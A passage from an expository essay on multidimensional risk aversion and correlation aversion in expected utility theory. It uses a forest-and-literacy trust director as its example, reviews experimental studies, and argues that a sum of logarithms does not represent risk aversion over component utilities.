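∂²v/∂x∂y = f′(u) · ∂²u/∂x∂y + f″(u) · (∂u/∂x)(∂u/∂y).

The last term is negative when f is concave. For u = x + y, the first term is zero, so any strictly concave f makes the director correlation averse. For u = xy, the first term is positive. With f = ln, the two terms are 1/(xy) and −1/(xy), which cancel, so a director whose utility is the sum of logs is indifferent to correlation. According to Eeckhoudt and colleagues, Yakar Kannai noted in 1980 that a sufficiently concave transformation can turn a positive cross-derivative negative. We therefore can't tell from the sign whether two goods are complements or substitutes in choices without risk.

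When two directors are in different groups, one is not necessarily more risk averse than the other overall. A director with ln(x + y) values the forest flip at 4.06 and a director with √(xy) values it at 4, so the second is slightly more averse to that gamble. But the first values the proportional flip at (3, 3) and the second values it at (5, 5), so the first is more averse to that one.

The restriction matters less if only one component is uncertain. With literacy fixed at 400 adults, all five directors rank the sure outcomes the same way, because they all prefer more forest to less. We can therefore compare their certainty equivalents directly, but that comparison doesn't extend to gambles over both components.

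### Splitting the risk premium

*Multidimensional Risk Aversion* (Eeckhoudt and colleagues, journal version 2023) divides the premium for a small gamble into two parts. One depends only on how the agent ranks sure outcomes, and the other changes when we transform the composite. The premium here is the amount of forest the director would give up, starting from the mean, to remove the risk in both components.

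The first part uses what they call compensated risk aversion. For forest, this is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient plus a correction for the cross-derivative:

−(∂²u/∂x²)/(∂u/∂x) + (∂²u/∂x∂y)/(∂u/∂y).

A concave transformation raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so the total stays the same. For a flip that either adds h to forest and takes k from literacy, or does the reverse, the second part of the premium is

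−½h² · (∂²u/∂x∂y)/(∂u/∂y) · (1 − mk/h)²,

where m is the amount of forest the director would exchange for one unit of literacy. If the flip moves her along a line of equally good outcomes, h equals mk and this part is zero. The same formula covers amounts that rise and fall together if we make k negative.

Suppose she starts from (5, 5) and faces a gamble between (6, 4) and (4, 6). For all three composites in the product group, both outcomes are as good as (4.8, 5), so she would give up as much as 0.2 square kilometres from (5, 5) to avoid the gamble. This premium is the same for xy as for the sum of logs because it reflects only her preference for balance. The composites do differ on the flip between (6, 6) and (4, 4).

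| Composite | Part fixed by sure choices | Other part | Premium for (6, 6) or (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln(x + y) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| xy | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| √(xy) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| ln x + ln y | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both directors with logarithmic utilities would give up 0.2 square kilometres to avoid the gamble. This premium comes entirely from the transformation for the log of the sum, and entirely from the part that choices between certain outcomes determine for the sum of logs.

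The zero point of this split is a convention, so a second part of zero doesn't show that the sum-of-logs director has no attitude to risk of her own. The second part is zero whenever the cross-derivative is zero, so the split in effect measures every composite against an additive one with the same ranking. Someone who measured against √(xy) instead, because it is neutral about proportional gambles, would attribute the whole 0.2 to risk aversion. The split is still useful for showing which differences between agents a transformation can account for.

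In an example from Eeckhoudt and colleagues, a person starts with 100 units of one good and 5 of another. A coin flip then either adds 1 to the first and takes 0.3 from the second, or does the reverse. The risk premium is 0.12 for √(xy), 0.19 for its logarithm and 0.22 for a more concave function. The part of the premium determined by choices without risk is 0.19 in all three cases.

### Gambles that leave a concave composite neutral

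The director whose composite is √(xy) finds the proportional flip exactly as good as its mean, even though her composite is curved. Kannai and colleagues studied when this happens. Gérard Debreu proved that if any concave composite produces a given ranking of sure outcomes, there is a least concave one, and all the others are concave transformations of it. For xᵃyᵇ, the least concave composite is the version whose exponents add up to 1, which is √(xy) when the exponents are equal.

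Along any straight line through (0, 0), y is a fixed multiple of x, so √(xy) is too. The director is therefore risk-neutral about any gamble whose outcomes all lie on one such line, such as a gamble between (1, 2) and (4, 8). She is not risk-neutral about an even chance of (1, 1) or (9, 4), because the gamble's expected utility is 3.5 while its mean outcome, (5, 2.5), has a utility of 3.54.

Kannai and colleagues show that, unless a composite is a plain weighted sum, it can be neutral towards a gamble only if it is the least concave composite for its ranking. The gamble's outcomes must also lie on a straight line where the composite's curvature is at a minimum, and that line must run in the direction in which the curvature vanishes. Some rankings have no such lines, so even their least concave composite is never neutral. Kannai and colleagues use this result to correct Kihlstrom, who had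 called the least concave utility "the risk neutral representation of preferences", although it is neutral only towards a special set of gambles.

The baseline also changes if only one component is uncertain. For forest gambles at a fixed level of literacy, the least concave composite in the product group is xy, which is linear in x. In the first table, xy gives the mean for the forest flip, while √(xy) gives the mean for the proportional flip. So anyone measuring how far a director departs from risk neutrality has to specify first which components are at risk.

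### What sure choices leave open

When a gamble involves only one good, its certainty equivalent is an amount of that good. When it involves several, we have to choose what to measure the certainty equivalent in. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, fixes a bundle, such as 1 square kilometre and 100 literate adults, and asks how many of these bundles for sure would be as good as the gamble. He considers valuations that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, never fall when the gamble improves, and never change the ranking of two gambles when the same independent risk is added to both.

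Whitmeyer proves that every such valuation is an average over simpler ones. Each of these first turns an outcome into a weighted sum Z of its components, with some set of weights, and then values the gamble at

(1/a) ln E[exp(aZ)],

where E is the average over the chances and a measures the attitude to risk. A negative a means aversion, a positive a means a liking for risk, and as a approaches zero the formula approaches the mean of Z.

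If the outcome is certain, a makes no difference, and the value is a weighted sum that uses the average of the sets of weights. Choices between certain outcomes therefore reveal only the average weights, not how the weights vary. Whitmeyer's example compares a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a sure (½, ½), for an agent whose average weights are ½ and ½. One such agent always uses equal weights, so Z is always ½ and she is indifferent. Another averages two valuations, one that counts only the first component and one that counts only the second. Under each valuation, the flip is a gamble between 1 and 0, worth 0.38 if a is −1. The second agent therefore prefers the sure (½, ½), which is worth ½, although she and the first agent agree about all certain outcomes.

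A director with a VNM utility has less freedom than this. If (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) are equally good when each is certain, the independence condition implies that a coin flip between the first two is as good as the third. Whitmeyer does not assume that condition, and his second agent violates it. If a VNM director ranks sure outcomes by x + y, the director's utility must be f(x + y) for some increasing function f, and choices among sure outcomes don't determine which one.

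His third requirement is also demanding. Among the five composites, only x + y both meets it and ranks sure outcomes by a weighted sum. The log of the sum fails the requirement because more literacy changes which forest gambles are worth taking. With 100 literate adults, a director with this composite values the forest flip at 3.47 square kilometres, so she prefers a sure 4 square kilometres. With 300 more literate adults under both options, she values the flip at 4.06 and takes it.

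### Chances of zero

Flips between 1 and 9 are a poor guide to how the director would treat disasters. Suppose the trust has (3, 3) and can start a project that would raise forest to 9 square kilometres if it succeeds but destroy all the forest if it fails. Literacy stays at 300 adults either way. With x + y or xy, the director accepts up to a 67% risk of failure. With ln(x + y), the limit is 50%, and with √(xy), it is 42%. With the sum of logs, she rejects any risk at all, because ln 0 is minus infinity.

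If failure would leave one hectare, though, the sum-of-logs director accepts a risk of up to 16%, and if it would leave a single square metre, she accepts up to 7%. No one who runs a forest trust cares much whether one square metre survives, but with this composite the director would accept a 5% risk if it did and reject even a one-in-a-billion risk if nothing did.

The sum of logs also can't rank gambles that might reduce a component to zero. A one-in-a-million chance of losing all the forest and a 99% chance of losing it both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the formula doesn't favor the safer project. Hardly any real project has a probability of total loss of exactly zero, so with realistic probabilities every option would often score the same. Adding an offset before taking logarithms avoids this. With ln(1 + x) for forest, the director accepts a risk of up to 40%, but this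 number depends on the offset.

### St Petersburg games

Bernoulli's logarithm gave a finite value to the game whose prize doubles with each throw. If the prizes are areas of forest, and the trust would otherwise have none, the game is worth 2 square kilometres under ln x. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so prizes that grow fast enough make the game's value infinite, as the mathematician Karl Menger observed in 1934.

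If the prize is 2^(2ⁿ) square kilometres when the first heads comes on throw n, the possible prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536, more than 4 billion, and so on. The logarithm of the prize doubles with each throw while the probability halves, so every throw adds ln 2 to the expected utility, and the total is infinite. A director whose utility is the sum of logs would give up all but one of her literate adults to play. She would do the same for a one-in-a-million chance to play, since a millionth of infinity is still infinite. This again violates continuity, because no mixture of the game with something worse is exactly as good as a sure (9, 9).

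The fifth prize is far larger than the Earth's land surface, which is about 150 million square kilometres. If prizes are capped at that area, the game is worth about 52 square kilometres. A bounded composite needs no cap, and with x/(1 + x) for forest, the unlimited game is worth 7.7 square kilometres.

The upper end of the logarithm is seldom a problem for a real trust. The sum-of-logs director will accept a 90% chance of halving her forest only if the other 10% multiplies it by at least 512. For a 99% chance, the factor is 2⁹⁹, or more than 10²⁹. The lower end causes more trouble, even if we rule out zero. An inverted version of the game would leave ¼ of a square kilometre, then 1/16, then 1/256, and so on. Every outcome leaves some forest, but the expected utility is minus infinity, and by the fourth throw the trust has only about 15 square metres.

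## Testing the composite against people's choices

A composite predicts which gambles the director will take, so her choices can show that it is wrong. But gambles on one component at a time are not enough to test it. Suppose she values the forest flip at 3 square kilometres whatever the literacy level, and a flip between 100 and 900 adults at 300 adults whatever the area of forest. The sum of logs fits these answers, but so do ln x + ln y + 0.2 ln x ln y and ln x + ln y − 0.2 ln x ln y. They fit because, at any fixed y, each is ln x times a positive constant, plus another constant.

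The three composites give different rankings only when both amounts vary. The matched flip is a coin flip between (9, 9) and (1, 1), and the mixed flip is one between (9, 1) and (1, 9). The composite with the plus sign ranks the matched flip higher, the one with the minus sign ranks the mixed flip higher, and the sum of logs ranks them equally. Peter and Rey (2022) point out in *The many faces of multivariate risk-taking* that a person's attitude to risk in each component is unrelated to whether she is correlation averse. They add that researchers often assume people dislike risks to wealth and risks to health but prefer wealth and health to be high or low together.

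Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, describe an early test that Detlof von Winterfeldt published in 1980. He asked 18 people about gambles over petrol and minced beef. One coin flip gave either both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of beef or nothing, and another gave either the petrol or the beef. He collected direct choices, ratings and cash values, although probably only the cash values affected what people received. All but two were clearly correlation averse, and this seemed unrelated to their attitudes to risk in a single good. But the sample was small, and some answers depended on how he asked.

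### Money at two dates

Several later experiments treat money now and money later as the two components. Economists usually assume the composite is discounted expected utility, which adds the utilities of the payments and gives later ones less weight. It predicts that people will be indifferent between the matched and mixed flips.

In 2009, Andersen and colleagues tested this with real money on a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. Each person made 40 choices between two lotteries. The first paid a large sum on one date and a small sum on another, with chance deciding which sum came earlier. The second paid either the large sum on both dates or the small sum on both. The sums were 3,850 and 100 kroner for some people and one of three other pairs for the rest. The odds varied from choice to choice, and when they were even, the first lottery was a mixed flip and the second a matched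 flip. Separate tasks measured people's aversion to risk on a single date and how much they discounted later payments.

The researchers fitted a composite with two kinds of curvature:

U = (D₁u(x) + D₂u(y))^(1−η)/(1−η), with u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r).

Here x and y are the two payments, D₁ and D₂ are the discount factors, r sets the curvature applied to each payment, and η sets the curvature applied to their total. The composite is additive if η is 0. It ranks lotteries as a weighted sum of logs does when η is 0 and r approaches 1, and as the log of a weighted sum does when r is 0 and η approaches 1. The estimates were 0.35 for r (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.42) and 0.32 for η (0.23 to 0.40). Both intervals exclude 0 and 1, so neither logarithmic composite fits, and no additive composite of this form does either.

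A gamble with an equal chance of two payments of 3,850 kroner or two of 100 kroner has a mean total of 3,950 kroner and an estimated risk premium of 1,522 kroner. Setting η to 0 without changing r would lower the premium to 910 kroner, so correlation aversion accounts for the other 612. Refitting the whole model with η fixed at 0 raises the estimate of r from 0.35 to 0.55, so an analyst who assumes an additive composite mistakes some of people's aversion to correlation for aversion to risk on a single date.

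The low value of r is weaker evidence against Bernoulli's logarithm, because x includes only the money from the experiment. The logarithm of someone's total wealth is almost straight over a few thousand kroner. But a sum of such logarithms is still additive, so it can't explain why people preferred the mixed lotteries.

People may also choose the mixed flip because they give too little weight to the chance of a good result. Suppose someone's composite is ln x + ln y, but she treats a 50% chance of the better outcome as 40%. She values the matched flip at 0.4 × 4.39 = 1.76. Both outcomes of the mixed flip are worth 2.20, so she prefers the mixed flip even though her composite is additive. Andersen and colleagues checked for this by letting the weights differ from the stated probabilities, and their estimate of η rose to 0.47.

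Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2020), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Risk*, used a method that does not require a formula for utility. They gave each of 103 students in Singapore 100 tokens to spend on four assets, and repeated this 41 times with different prices. Each asset paid out on one side of a coin and on one date, either one week or nine weeks later. The students received the proceeds of one randomly chosen decision, and earned 22 Singapore dollars on average.

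The researchers measured how much of a student's budget would have to be wasted for her choices to fit a given kind of preference. Suppose a student buys 100 units of early money on heads at 0.5 tokens each, and 50 units of late money on tails at 1 token each. If late money on heads costs 0.8 tokens per unit, she could have bought the same chance of the same late payment for 10 tokens less. Someone indifferent to correlation would have made that switch, so by that standard she wasted 10% of her budget. A correlation-averse student might pay the extra 10 tokens to avoid the risk of getting nothing on both dates.

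The table shows the share of students whose choices fit each assumption with a given amount of waste. The last two rows add the assumptions that students prefer to get money earlier and don't care which side of the coin pays.

| Assumption | At most 5% waste | At most 10% waste |
|---|---|---|
| Some utility function | 90.3% | 97.1% |
| Indifference to correlation | 22.3% | 56.3% |
| Correlation aversion | 75.7% | 89.3% |
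| Correlation seeking | 26.2% | 52.4% |

The shares overlap because the definitions of aversion and seeking both allow indifference. Aversion fitted better than seeking for 68% of the students, and seeking fitted better for 6%. An additive composite is therefore wrong for most of them, although the error is at most a tenth of the budget for more than half.

In every round, 49% of the students left at least one asset unbought. These choices also contradict a sum of logs of the payments, because a payment of zero would have a utility of minus infinity. Each student also received a fee of 6 Singapore dollars on each date, and including it in the logarithm would allow such choices. But the composite would still be additive and predict indifference to correlation.

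Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, asked people what sum paid immediately would be as good as each lottery. They did not ask for direct comparisons because seeing two options side by side can exaggerate the difference. The lotteries included a matched flip, a mixed flip and an independent version, in which each date had its own coin. On average, people valued the mixed flip most and the matched flip least, but between 29% and 46% of them were indifferent to correlation, and between 21% and 31% liked it.

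These shares are much larger than the 5% or so that Andersen and colleagues classed as indifferent or correlation-seeking. But the Danish figure comes from a model's predictions rather than a count of individual choices, and such predictions can miss differences between people who look alike in the data.

The independent lottery also tests whether any VNM composite fits. It gives (9, 9), (1, 1), (9, 1) and (1, 9) a chance of ¼ each, which is the same as tossing a coin to decide between the matched flip and the mixed flip. Its expected utility must therefore lie halfway between theirs:

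EU(independent) = ½EU(matched) + ½EU(mixed).

Someone who prefers the independent lottery to the matched flip must also prefer the mixed flip to the independent lottery. Most of Rohde and Yu's subjects did not do this, so no composite, additive or otherwise, fits their answers exactly. Rounding may explain some of the discrepancies, since people had to state a sum for each lottery, but uneven weighting of probabilities could also cause them.

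Money at two dates is also an awkward model for forest and literacy, because people can move money between dates by saving or borrowing, but the director can't convert forest into reading lessons. If people can save and borrow freely, only the total value of the payments matters to them, and anyone averse to risk in that total will prefer the mixed flip.

### Health, aid and other people's money

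Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, studied money and length of life. Participants made hypothetical choices between two coin flips. For losses, one flip took away either some money or some years of life, and the other took away both or neither. For gains, the flips added money and years in the same way. People were correlation averse for gains, as in most of the experiments with money, but correlation seeking for losses.

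For gains, they also preferred to face an uncertain length of life when they had more money rather than less. If their utility were an additive composite, they would be indifferent, because the uncertainty would reduce their utility by the same amount at any level of wealth.

Some VNM composites could still explain the reversal between gains and losses. The starting amounts were the same, so gains led to higher final amounts than losses did. A composite such as xy/(10 + xy), whose cross-derivative is positive for small amounts and negative for large ones, could therefore produce the reversal. To test whether the wording matters, a researcher can describe the same final outcomes once as gains from a low starting point and once as losses from a high one. If people's choices differ between the two descriptions, no function of the final amounts alone can explain them.

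Other studies suggest that the direction depends on the components. Attema and colleagues report that for length of life and chronic illness, people typically prefer a coin flip between a long life without pain and a short life with pain to a coin flip between a long life with pain and a short life without it. This is correlation seeking, and it makes sense if pain lowers the value of every extra year. A composite that multiplies length of life by its quality would account for this preference.

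In *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015) paired a person's own wealth with waiting time in one experiment and with someone else's wealth in another. Because more waiting is worse, the mixed flip offers either more money after a long wait or less money after a short one. Rohde and Yu report that people preferred negative correlation over time when they chose directly.

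When one component is someone else's wealth, inequality also matters. The matched flip leaves both people equally well off, while the mixed flip leaves one far ahead, so a person who dislikes inequality may choose the matched flip. If her composite were ln x + ln y, she would prefer a certain (5, 5) to a certain (9, 1) but would still be indifferent between the flips.

The study closest to the director's case is by Lata Gangadharan, Glenn Harrison and Anke Leroux, who asked private donors about foreign aid with uncertain results for two components, access to water and better sanitation. Andersen and colleagues report that the donors were correlation averse. But aid agencies tend to present such goals as complementary, which would suit donors who want them to succeed or fail together. A trust that relies on its donors' preferences might therefore choose a different composite from a trust that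 relies on its staff's.

### When people judge each component separately

Indifference between the matched and mixed flips does not prove that someone has an additive composite. She may look at the forest gamble and the literacy gamble one at a time and never think about the pairs. Economists call this narrow bracketing. In Zhang's *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (2021), a narrow bracketer replaces each component's lottery with its certainty equivalent and then combines the two amounts:

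V = w(CE₁, CE₂).

Here CE₁ and CE₂ are the certainty equivalents for forest and literacy, and w ranks sure outcomes. The matched and mixed flips have the same forest lottery and the same literacy lottery, so she values them equally whatever w is.

A series of choices can expose narrow bracketing. Suppose a director ranks sure outcomes by x + y but values a coin flip between 1 and 9 in either component the same as a sure 3. She prefers both a sure (9, 1) and a sure (1, 9) to (4, 4), because 10 is more than 8. But if we offer her a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9), she treats it as (3, 3), which totals 6, and chooses (4, 4) instead. She has turned down a gamble even though she prefers both of its possible outcomes to what she took, which no VNM composite allows.

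The error can also go the other way. Suppose a director ranks sure outcomes by xy but values each coin flip at its mean. She prefers (4, 4) to either (9, 1) or (1, 9), yet she chooses a coin flip between those two over (4, 4) because she treats the flip as (5, 5).

If she ranks sure outcomes by xy and values every gamble on a single component using the logarithm, no choice between gambles can expose her. Her certainty equivalents satisfy ln CE₁ = E[ln x] and ln CE₂ = E[ln y], where E is the average over the chances, so

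ln CE₁ + ln CE₂ = E[ln x] + E[ln y] = E[ln x + ln y].

She therefore makes the same choices as someone whose VNM utility is the sum of logs. Zhang points out that expected utility with an additive composite belongs to both models. The distinction could still matter if narrow bracketing is only a shortcut. We can list the combined results for each side of the coin and ask whether she still finds the flips equally good.

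People may also think about both components together but ignore how they are correlated. Zhang calls this correlation neglect. They treat the matched and mixed flips alike, as if all four pairs had a chance of ¼. To distinguish this from narrow bracketing, we can use the test for utility independence and ask people to value the forest flip at two levels of literacy. Someone who neglects correlation but has the composite ln(x + y) gives a higher value when more adults can read, while a narrow bracketer gives the same value both times.

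Narrow bracketing seems to be common. Zhang cites an experiment by Andrew Ellis and David Freeman in which most people bracketed either narrowly or broadly, and only about 5% were best described as in between. So some of the people whom Rohde and Yu found indifferent to correlation may have been bracketing narrowly rather than following an additive composite. Those who were correlation averse can't have been valuing both components separately.

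Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, explain why additivity is so easy to assume by accident. If a ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and more is better, then two harmless-sounding conditions together force the composite to be additive. The first is that improving the gamble on any one component always improves the whole. The second is that improving the sure outcome on either side of the coin always does too. A correlation-averse director has to give up one of these conditions. If she has a VNM utility, she gives up the first, because whether a forest gamble is an improvement depends on what happens to literacy.

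The same paper defends paying people for one randomly chosen decision, the method Lanier and colleagues used. This gives people a reason to answer honestly if they treat each decision as if it were the only one. In a good experiment, people therefore treat each decision separately but consider both components within it. Describing the gamble by outcome ("heads: 9 square kilometres and 100 adults") instead of as two separate lotteries helps them do this.

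### Three choices to offer

A practitioner can separate the five composites compared earlier with three choices:

1. For certain, would the director rather have (9, 1) or (4, 4)?
2. With literacy fixed at 400 adults, would she rather have a sure 4.5 square kilometres of forest or the coin flip between 1 and 9?
3. Would she rather have the mixed flip, (9, 1) or (1, 9), or the matched flip, (9, 9) or (1, 1), or does she find them equally good?

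| Composite | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | (9, 1) | flip | equally good |
| ln(x + y) | (9, 1) | sure 4.5 | mixed |
| xy | (4, 4) | flip | matched |
| √(xy) | (4, 4) | sure 4.5 | matched |
| ln x + ln y | (4, 4) | sure 4.5 | equally good |

Each answer rules out the composites whose entry in that column differs from her choice. For example, if she chooses (4, 4), the sure 4.5 and the mixed flip, all five composites are wrong, but −1/(xy) would fit her answers.

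If the director says the two flips are equally good, we should use the small-improvement test. We add 5% more forest to both outcomes of one flip and ask her to choose, then repeat the question with the extra forest in the other flip instead. With either additive composite, she would choose the flip with the extra forest each time. If she chooses the same flip both times, she has a preference about correlation.

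If she passes this check, we can test next for narrow bracketing by offering her a choice between a sure (4, 4) and the mixed flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9). If her utility is x + y, she should take the flip, and if it is ln x + ln y, she should take (4, 4). If she prefers both (9, 1) and (1, 9) to (4, 4) when each is certain, but refuses the flip, she is probably judging the components separately.

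The amounts should come from the range of results the trust expects, and the third choice is worth repeating with smaller amounts and with losses. The table's answers to the first choice depend on the equal weights and the units used here. In the third choice, a firm preference for either flip rules out every additive composite, whatever the weights or units.

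## Why a sum of logs is not risk aversion over the separate utilities

A director whose composite utility is ln x + ln y is risk averse about the area of forest, x, and the number of adults, y, because the composite is concave in both amounts. She is risk neutral about the utilities she gets from forest and literacy, ln x and ln y, because the composite is their sum.

### Relabelling the quantities

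Let v = ln x and w = ln y. The composite is then v + w, a sum with no curvature. Nothing about the director has changed, since we have only renamed the same numbers. The table shows the forest flip on both scales.

| | Forest in km², x | v = ln x |
|---|---|---|
| Worse result | 1 | 0 |
| Better result | 9 | 2.20 |
| Mean | 5 | 1.10 |
| Sure amount that is as good | 3 | 1.10 |
| Risk premium | 2 | 0 |

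The director is indifferent between the flip and a sure 3 square kilometres. She is risk averse in x, because the sure amount is 2 square kilometres less than the flip's expected forest, but the two options have the same expected v. Both columns describe the same choice, so aversion in x can't be evidence of aversion in v.

A person can also be risk averse in one component and risk loving in another. Friedman, in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, describes a patient who will die in fifteen years without an operation. The operation has a 50% chance of giving the patient thirty years and a 50% chance of being fatal. The patient most wants to bring up children, and thirty years is long enough for that but fifteen is not, so the patient chooses the operation. This person is risk loving in years of life and probably risk averse in dollars. If 0, 15 and 30 years have utilities of 0, 0.3 and 1, the operation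 is worth 0.5, which is the mean of the utilities of its two outcomes, so the patient is risk neutral in utility.

The director's composite might likewise be ln x + y², if a literacy campaign gains momentum as it grows. She would value a coin flip between 1 and 9 square kilometres the same as a certain 3, and one between 100 and 900 adults the same as a certain 640 or so. With v = ln x and w = y², the composite is again v + w, although v is concave in x and w is convex in y.

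With ln(x + y), relabelling works at only one level of literacy at a time. When 400 adults can read, the component utility for forest is ln(x + 4), and the forest flip has a mean of 2.09 on that scale. If only 100 adults can read, the director values the flip at 3.47 square kilometres. That is 2.01 on the ln(x + 4) scale, below the flip's mean, so she seems averse to risk in the component utility. If 900 can read, she values the flip at 4.42 square kilometres, or 2.13, and seems to love risk. She seems to change because her component utility is actually ln(x + 1) when 100 adults can read and ln(x + 9) when 900 can. When a composite fails utility independence, we have to state the level of the other component at which we measured the utility.

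### The straight-line proof

A short proof covers every composite at once. Let U be the director's composite, and let u₁ be her component utility for forest when 400 adults can read. By definition, the expected value of u₁ ranks her forest lotteries at that level of literacy. The expected value of U ranks all her lotteries, so it ranks those as well. Two VNM utilities for the same lotteries can differ only in their zero and their unit, which means that

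U(x, 4) = A·u₁(x) + B, with A positive.

If we plot the composite against u₁, we therefore get a straight line. If we plot ln u₁ against u₁, we get a curve. So when someone proposes ln u₁ + ln u₂ as the composite, either u₁ is not a component utility or the director does not maximise the composite's expected value. (The proof needs at least three amounts of forest that she doesn't rank equally, because any two points lie on a straight line.)

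The straightness is less surprising if we think of utility as a probability. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) interprets a lottery's expected utility as the probability that it outperforms an independent benchmark lottery. For the director, the benchmark would be a random area between 1 and 9 square kilometres, with probability ln x/ln 9 of falling below x. A sure 3 exceeds the benchmark half the time. In the forest flip, 9 always exceeds it and 1 never does, so the flip also exceeds it half the time. To be averse to risk in this utility, the director would have to prefer a 50% chance of exceeding the benchmark to a coin flip between certainly exceeding it and certainly not, which is also a 50% chance.

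If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she can't have extra risk aversion on top of ln x, because any further aversion changes the shape of her utility function and she is risk-neutral in the new utility. Suppose she strictly prefers a sure 3 square kilometres to the forest flip, and is indifferent only when the sure amount falls to 2.25. Then ln x is not her component utility. One function that fits her answer is −1/√x, which is −1 at 1 square kilometre, −⅓ at 9 and −⅔ at 2.25. The flip's expected utility is the mean of −1 and −⅓, which is −⅔, the same as the utility of a sure 2.25.

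An agent who violates the axioms can be averse to risk in utility, but a logarithm inside the composite would not describe her. Ryan Doody, a philosopher at Brown University, notes that expected utility theory in effect treats agents as risk neutral, because it considers only a gamble's local features. Lara Buchak's alternative allows such an agent to care about global features too, such as the gamble's minimum or its spread. The chapter *Risk* observes that no assignment of utilities to money fits the choices many people make in Allais's problem. Taking logarithms only assigns different utilities, so it can't fit those choices either.

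The proof also applies to composites without logarithms. Andersen and colleagues fitted their Danish data with a curve u for each payment and a second curve for the total. With the later payment fixed, their composite is not a straight line in u, so u can't be the component utility for early payments, even though the model looks like risk aversion over a sum of utilities. If we ignore discounting, a coin flip between 100 and 3,850 kroner is worth about 1,520 kroner under u alone. Under the whole composite, it is worth about 1,270 if the later payment is 100 kroner and about 1,430 if it is 3,850.

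### When the composite must be a weighted sum

A composite can pass the straight-line test without being additive. The product u₁u₂ and the two-component form with its interaction term are both linear in u₁ when u₂ is fixed. Ruling them out requires further assumptions.

The essay *zero utils why utility wants to be additive* retells a theorem of Harsanyi's about the utilities of different people, and its proof carries over to components. Suppose that the overall utility of any lottery depends only on the expected utility of each component. Choose an outcome O and set both component utilities and the overall utility to 0 there. Then the argument runs as follows:

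- Take an outcome with component utilities u₁ and u₂ and overall utility U, and mix it with O so that it has probability p. The expected values are pu₁, pu₂ and pU. Scaling both component utilities by p therefore scales the overall utility by p.
- By this scaling, an outcome with component utilities u₁ and 0 is worth k₁u₁ for some constant k₁, and one with 0 and u₂ is worth k₂u₂.
- A coin flip between those two outcomes has expected component utilities ½u₁ and ½u₂, and it is worth ½(k₁u₁ + k₂u₂).
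- An outcome with component utilities u₁ and u₂ is worth twice as much, again by scaling, so its overall utility is k₁u₁ + k₂u₂.

The composite ln u₁ + ln u₂ fails at the first step because halving both utilities lowers it by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, whatever its starting value, rather than halving it. The product u₁u₂ also fails, because halving both utilities divides it by four.

According to the essay, Harsanyi's argument also requires outcomes in which one utility changes while the others stay at zero. This requirement could fail for two business partners if one partner's utility is the company's profits and the other's is the logarithm of those profits. It is a mild assumption for the director, because she can protect more forest without teaching anyone to read. Her doubts should be about the starting assumption that her overall utility depends only on the expected utility of each component,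 which is false if she has any preference between the matched flip and the mixed flip.

### Taking the logarithm twice

An analyst who measures the director's utility for forest and then takes its logarithm to allow for her risk aversion counts that aversion twice, because the measured utility already includes it.

Suppose the director is indifferent between a sure 3 square kilometres and the forest flip, and her other answers about forest fit the logarithm as well. Her component utility is then ln x + k, where k can be any constant, because the zero of a VNM utility is arbitrary. If the analyst sets k to 1, the flip is between utilities of 1 and 3.20. The composite now contains ln(ln x + 1), so the certainty equivalent C satisfies

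ln C + 1 = √(1 × 3.20) = 1.79,

and C is 2.20 square kilometres. The director has already said 3. With other constants, the analyst gets other answers.

| Constant k | Certainty equivalent after the second logarithm, in km² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 2.98 |

The analyst can get any figure between 1 and 3 by choosing k. If k is 0, the formula contains ln 0 and gives the flip a value of minus infinity. The figure is close to 3 only when k is very large, because the second logarithm is then almost straight over the relevant range.

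A change of units can also add the constant. If the analyst records forest in hectares, the component utility becomes ln(100x), or ln x + 4.61, and taking the second logarithm gives a certainty equivalent of 2.70 square kilometres. The certainty equivalent changes because the new unit shifts the arbitrary zero of u₁. Changing the unit of u₁ itself has no effect, because multiplying u₁ by 4 only adds ln 4 to its logarithm.

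It also affects choices that involve no risk. Suppose the director's true composite is ln x + ln y, so that (9, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 9) are equally good. The analyst combines u₁ = ln x + 1 and u₂ = ln y + 10 as ln u₁ + ln u₂, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product u₁u₂. The products are 32.0 for (9, 1), 23.3 for (3, 3) and 12.2 for (1, 9). If we swap the two constants, (1, 9) comes first and (9, 1) last. So the director's plan for next year could depend on two arbitrary constants.

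Multiplying utilities makes sense when something fixes their zeros. In bargaining theory, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem*, an essay about combining several values into one weighted sum, gives an example in which two people pool their money for a single ticket that might win a koala, a lemur or a macaw. The first ticket has an expected utility of 0.66 for one person and 1.24 for the other. The second has 0.64 and 1.86. With no ticket, they would have 0.635 and 1. The gains multiply to 0.006 for the first ticket and 0.0043 for the second, so the Nash solution favours the first. If we instead measured each utility from that person's worst result, the products would be 0.82 and 1.19, and we would choose the second ticket.

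The two people have a reason to measure utility from the point where they buy nothing. The director has no such point, because forest and literacy are not parties to a bargain. Even in bargaining, the product is used to select a compromise between two agents and is not a VNM utility for either of them.

### The charge that this is true only by definition

People in online forums often object that this argument is circular. We define VNM utility as the quantity whose expected value the agent maximises, so she must be risk-neutral about it. On this view, the proof adds nothing about the director that the definition did not already contain.

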